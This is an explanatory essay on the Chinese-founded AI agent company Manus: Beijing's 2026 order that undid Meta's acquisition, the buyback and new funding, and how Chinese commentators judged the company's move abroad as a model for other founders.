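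China later also blocked the Japanese group SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion, because the sale included operations in China. SoftBank and ABB are considering leaving those operations out, according to a 联合早报 column of 3 December 2026. Meta and Manus had no such option, because Manus had already closed most of its Chinese business and could not change where its product was first developed.

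Users have mattered more in Washington's treatment of TikTok. Its parent, ByteDance, is also a Cayman Islands company with Chinese founders and large operations in China. In January 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld the law that forced a sale of TikTok's American business, citing the app's roughly 170 million American users and the data they produced. Foreign users can therefore give another government a reason to act, while Beijing still has its own. Manus was much smaller than TikTok and no American authority has treated it this way, but a consumer product that succeeded on the scale Xiao hoped for would be closer to TikTok's position.

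### The buyback and the new funding

Undoing the purchase took four months. On 11 August 2026 Manus told users that it was separating from Meta. It would delete the data that some users had created since 29 December, the day of the purchase, and those users would lose access to their accounts for about two days. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that they could save a copy of their data on 23 August and restore it on 25 August. This was probably as close as the company could get to reversing the purchase. Shares can be returned to their previous owners, but Meta's engineers had worked beside Manus's for months and would still have the knowledge they had gained.

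Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, all earlier shareholders, bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to people close to the company quoted in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, with Xiao, Zhang and Ji in charge. It released Manus 2.0 and Cue, a personal assistant, on 28 September.

On 8 October the company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. The round was led by Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and IDG Capital, an investment firm long known in China for its dollar funds. 联合早报 reports that all of the money was new and did not go towards repaying Meta. Excluding the new money, the company was valued at about $3.5 billion, 75 percent more than the reported buyback price two months earlier.

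The order therefore did little financial damage. Manus's original investors had already received their returns from the sale, Meta got its money back, and the investors who bought the company back soon held shares worth much more on paper. A person close to the deal told 联合早报 that everyone had gained, and that the handling of Manus could guide China's treatment of other multinational companies, though that person had an obvious interest in describing the outcome favorably. The result depended on a product that was still selling well and on Chinese investors who could raise $2 billion in a few months, and a weaker company might have found no buyer.

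The restrictions on Xiao and Ji have ended too. Xiao has travelled between China and Singapore since then, and was in Singapore for the September launch.

### Singapore, Beijing and a product for China

Manus has kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore's Tanjong Pagar district, where it has a little over 100 employees, and its offices in Japan and San Francisco. Its new jobs are in Beijing, where Xiao said the company received more than a thousand applications within a day of the 2.0 launch. The person close to the deal says Chinese capital now dominates the ownership. Manus is therefore more Chinese than it was in late 2025, both in its shareholders and in where it will do new development. Its planned product for the Chinese market would add Chinese users.

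Xiao can still pursue his strategy of selling to foreigners, but his company no longer depends on looking foreign, which probably makes dealing with regulators in Beijing easier. The company will have further obligations for its Chinese product, including the registration rules that Manus avoided while it served only foreigners.

The new ownership makes it harder for Manus to accept American money. If Chinese investors hold at least half of the company, it meets one of the Treasury's tests wherever its headquarters are, and an American investor would have to rely on the argument that Manus only builds on other companies' models. The rule can also apply to Americans who invest through a foreign fund if they know that the fund will probably put money into Chinese AI. This could affect investors in dollar funds such as IDG's, although it is unclear whose money went into the October round.

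On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed widening these rules under a law that Congress passed in December 2025. The proposal covers six fields, including AI and, for the first time, biotechnology, and the Treasury is taking comments until 7 December, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The Treasury could add more fields, the Hong Kong site now Finance reports. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" and reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). The ministry argued that the proposal stretches the idea of national security too far. Six months earlier, China had undone Meta's purchase on national security grounds.

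China has tightened its rules since the order. New regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, according to Cheng's *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (2026) in the magazine FinanceAsia. The regulations may make it harder for future founders to build a product in China and then move it abroad. China's securities regulator has also become stricter about "red chip" listings, in which a Chinese business sells shares through a holding company abroad, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

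## How Chinese commentators judged his path as a model

Chinese opinion of Xiao's path changed with Manus's fortunes. Nine days after Meta announced its purchase of Manus, the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) described the company's fall from "national pride" to "runaway" in less than a year. In April, state media accused the company of evading Chinese law. By October, many people in China saw a comeback.

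The commentators were also judging different things. Founders mostly talked about selling to foreign users, while state media and lawyers talked about moving the company to Singapore and selling it to Meta. Someone could admire his success with foreign users and still condemn the move and the sale without contradiction.

### A path to copy

Many Chinese AI founders were already planning to build for users abroad by mid-2024, well before Manus. Li Bojie, who had left Huawei to start a company, explained his reasons to Liang in *Is It Difficult to Develop Large Models Domestically?*, an article for the Chinese news site Sohu. He was about to release a service abroad that recommended AI models and products to consumers. He said he needed paying customers because every use of a large model costs money, and that users abroad are more able and willing to pay. In China he would also have faced WeChat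 and Alipay, which could easily become where people go to use AI.

Li does not mention Xiao, but Li's reasons may explain why Xiao found the Chinese market harder. Both men chose consumer products that depend on costly models, so the same financial calculations probably applied to both.

Other companies had made the same choice by then. The research firm Feifan counted more than 70 Chinese AI products with over 10,000 monthly visits abroad in early June 2024, twice as many as six months earlier. People in the industry expected one of them, the image editor Fotor, to make a profit of 70 to 80 million yuan that year.

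But popularity abroad did not always bring in much money. Talkie, a character chat app from MiniMax, had 14 million downloads in a year and total revenue of just over $800,000, or about six cents per download. People pay more readily for an agent that does their office work than for a chat companion, so Manus's revenue is a poor guide to what other consumer products can earn. Li thought start-ups had opportunities only in work that large companies had overlooked or did not want to do.

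Manus is also weaker evidence than it seems that a team in China can win paying users abroad. The team built and launched Manus in China but had left the country by the time the company announced its revenue in August 2025. Monica is a better example because the team was still in China while the product grew, but Monica had trouble collecting money.

ZhenFund has been Xiao's most consistent investor, from Monica's beginnings to the October 2026 round. This is good evidence that the fund believes in him, but founders have reason to be careful about copying its judgment. A venture fund can succeed even if most of its companies fail, as long as one does very well, while a founder usually has only one company at a time.

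### A forced choice

Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of the technology publication The Information, thinks founders have less freedom than this suggests. She told Analyse Asia in September 2025 that a Chinese company could once succeed at home and then expand, but that consumer software companies now have to choose from the start between Chinese users and users everywhere else.

Her main reason is censorship. An agent that carries out tasks also produces text and images, and in China the company is responsible for that content. She rejects the explanation that Manus left because the Chinese market was too competitive, which was one of Li Bojie's reasons for going abroad. She also says that "Chinese" has become a somewhat toxic label in the West and that many founders want to shed it.

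MiniMax's experience supports her on censorship. Its Chinese companion app Glow was taken down after complaints, and the company turned to foreign users. Li Bangzhu, who runs a ranking of AI products, told Liang that for companion apps in China, "once something goes wrong, it's over". The risk is smaller for office agents, which Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all offer in China. Manus's American model suppliers also did not allow it to serve Chinese users, a reason for going abroad that Yang does not discuss.

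Her host, Bernard Leong, objected that ByteDance serves both markets, with Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. Yang replied that censorship and data rules still prevented ByteDance from offering one product in both. Her rule is therefore about products. A company can serve both markets if it can pay for two products and two teams, so the choice is hardest for small start-ups.

Manus's plan for a separate Chinese version fits this reading. Xiao could hardly have built two versions in 2022, when he had a small team and one browser extension, but in 2026 he has more than $500 million of new money. If the plan works, it will show that a company can start abroad and enter China later, the reverse of the order Yang says is no longer possible. But few founders who start abroad will have as much money to spend on a second product.

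### Where to start

Founders also disagree about whether to start with a Chinese company and move it later, or to set up abroad from the beginning. Li Bojie registered his company in the United States from the start. He thought a small start-up was unlikely to face the kind of pressure TikTok did, but might have more difficulty as it grew. Genspark, another agent company with Chinese founders, incorporated in California.

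HeyGen, which makes AI video software, started with a Chinese company and later closed it. In 2024 this looked like ordinary business practice. Li Bangzhu explained that some suppliers were moving their legal registration abroad because corporate customers might worry if they saw a Chinese company behind a product. Manus made much the same move a year later. But HeyGen had not sold itself to an American technology giant, so its quiet move is little evidence of how Beijing would have treated such a sale.

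After the April 2026 order, the timing of a company's move abroad mattered much more. A Chinese blogger who had praised Manus since its launch week argued in *Two "Firsts" in One Company* (2026) that building a product in China and then moving the company was no longer enough. The blogger advised founders who want to sell their company to a foreign buyer to build a team and earn revenue abroad before they raise money, and ideally before they release the product. For founders who want a stock market listing, the blogger recommended staying a mainland company from the start so they can list directly in Hong Kong.

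This advice is sensible, but founders who follow it must decide how they will eventually sell their shares before they know whether anyone wants the product. Xiao could try out Monica cheaply because his engineers were in Wuhan, and a founder who hires abroad from the first day gives up that advantage.

Registering abroad early would probably not be enough either. Butterfly Effect had a Singapore company about two years before it released Manus, but people in China wrote the first version. Li's use of foreign teams may have protected him better than his American registration. He spent nine in the morning to three in the afternoon in meetings with these teams, which did development and testing for him remotely, so at least some of his technology came from outside China.

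### The charge of "洗澡式出海"

Critics had warned Manus about its break with China long before the order. In July 2025, the month the team left, The Star's column *Manus AI's 'de-China' playbook is a trap* described Manus as doing everything it could to cut its ties to the mainland. According to Chinese media reports collected by Asia Times, Manus had more than 120 staff on the mainland and moved about 40 core members to Singapore. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website.

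联合早报 reports that state media later called this kind of conduct "洗澡式出海", literally "bathing-style going out to sea", meaning going overseas to wash off one's origins. The phrase probably comes from a commentary that the state broadcaster CCTV published on the day of the order. Geopolitechs' *China’s Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* translates the commentary as an attack on "round-tripping-style globalization".

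CCTV objected that Manus did its early research in China with Chinese engineers and technology, then moved its key people and technology abroad until the Chinese company had only minor functions left, and finally sold the whole business to Meta. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry, told CCTV that if the government allowed this, more companies might do the same for their own profit and harm national development and security.

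None of this was an objection to foreign customers. On 29 April Yuyuan Tantian, the state media account, published a reply to people who feared a wider crackdown, headlined "Blocking the Manus acquisition is not about restricting AI companies from going global". The account pointed out that China had never prohibited companies from investing abroad or opening headquarters in Singapore, and acknowledged that "U.S. factors" had helped drive Manus there. It advised AI companies to "go global when ready", as Wong reports in *Is China's Manus block a warning for other AI firms*. Zhu Youping of the State Information Center, part of the planning agency that issued the order, likewise called the decision "a ban on evading regulation".

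The English term "Singapore washing" is broader than the Chinese charge. Asia Times uses it for Chinese companies that move or spin off a business to Singapore to raise capital, which became attractive after Washington restricted American investment in Chinese AI. State media also objected that Manus had transferred its core business and that a foreign buyer was taking control. Neither objection applies to a founder who opens a Singapore office to sell software. The commentaries don't make clear whether the charge extends to a founder who moves there to raise money from several minority investors, an intermediate case that is probably more common than a sale to a company like Meta.

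Some Chinese critics went further than the state did. A business columnist in Guangdong who writes as Shengchandui accused Manus of "technology smuggling" and said that much of its data came from Chinese users. He gives no evidence for the claim about data. Manus was designed for users abroad, though some people in China could evidently reach its website until the company blocked them. Geopolitechs found that many Chinese internet users thought the order was justified, and that some enjoyed watching the deal collapse.

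Other defenders of the order cared more about its effect on later founders. *Manus 的結局真相*, a Chinese-language Substack post that relays a lawyer's article, argues that a company of a hundred people hardly matters to Chinese AI, but that the precedent will make others hesitate to take their technology abroad. The lawyer adds that Washington could bring criminal charges against the founders of an American company that moved to Singapore and sold its core technology to a Chinese internet giant, which makes Beijing's response look mild. Ren (2026), in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened*, also sided with Beijing, but compared the abruptness of the decision with the halting of Ant Group's share sale in 2020.

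The blogger who had praised Manus thought Xiao had made no real mistake. In his view, the path was open in mid-2025 and closed by April 2026, and Manus was unlucky to be on it when the rule changed. This is only half right. Nobody could have known that the office would apply its rules to a company based in Singapore, but Meta and Manus could have consulted the reviewers before the deal. Robert Wu, a Substack writer cited by Semafor, blames the founders' naivety, which seems more accurate, since they could have seen that asking first would be safer without predicting the outcome.

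The same blogger also took the order as a compliment to Manus, which Chinese critics had dismissed as a "wrapper" since its launch. He argued that the state would not use its strictest measure to protect an empty shell. But he also thought the government's main aim was to set a precedent, and a fairly ordinary product would have served that purpose, so the order is weaker evidence of the product's quality than its paying customers are.

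### A recovery, or a warning

Several predictions from April looked wrong by the autumn. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor quoted in Singapore Management University's *China halts $2 billion Manus acquisition*, expected Manus to be the biggest loser. The blogger doubted that anyone would fully undo the deal, and the Substack post called the order almost unenforceable because China had no authority over a Singapore company. They were right about the knowledge that Meta's engineers kept, but the shares could be returned without Singapore's help because the founders were in China and Chinese shareholders were willing to buy the company back.

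Chinese commentators treated the new funding Manus announced in October as a successful restart ("重启"), according to 联合早报. The round was one of the largest ever raised by a Chinese company building AI applications, and it made Manus the most valuable Chinese start-up in AI agents.

Lin Pingying, a columnist for the same newspaper, was still positive on 3 December. She described Manus's escape with the idiom "金蝉脱壳", in which a golden cicada slips out of its shell, and judged that the company had landed smoothly ("平稳落地"). She credited the product and the investors' money, and concluded that a company can be very resilient if it makes a product people want and keeps improving it. Xiao had sounded relieved after the release of Manus 2.0, writing that he had expected the journey to end as a footnote but might now have the chance to write a chapter.

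Lin also warned that Manus's difficulties had not entirely disappeared and that more technology companies would be caught between governments. She was optimistic partly because people close to the company told her that operations had stabilized. Xiao and Ji were also unable to leave China for several months, and a founder deciding whether to copy them might reasonably care more about that than about the company's valuation.

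Commentators disagree about whether the affair will draw founders back to China. The day after the order, the state-run Global Times published an editorial calling the country "fertile ground" for AI and hoping that companies "including Manus" would grow there. Xiao's hiring in Beijing and his planned Chinese product fit that hope. But he made those choices after losing his foreign owner and with mostly Chinese investors behind him, so they are weak evidence of what a founder with more freedom would prefer. Andy Browne of Semafor predicted in May that at least some founders would leave China.

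There is little evidence yet that other companies have changed course because of Manus. StepFun, a Chinese model developer, began giving up its Cayman Islands structure to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, but it completed that reorganization on 2 April, more than three weeks before the order. China's securities regulator was already pushing companies to give up such structures. MiniMax had also shown that founders could do well without a foreign buyer. Its shares rose 109 percent on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, while Meta's purchase of Manus was under review.

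The blogger expected a wave of start-ups to change their legal structures within 12 to 18 months, mainly because investors would start asking about Manus before investing. That period does not end until October 2027. Even then, the change may be hard to measure, because founders who start in California or Singapore will have no Chinese company to close.
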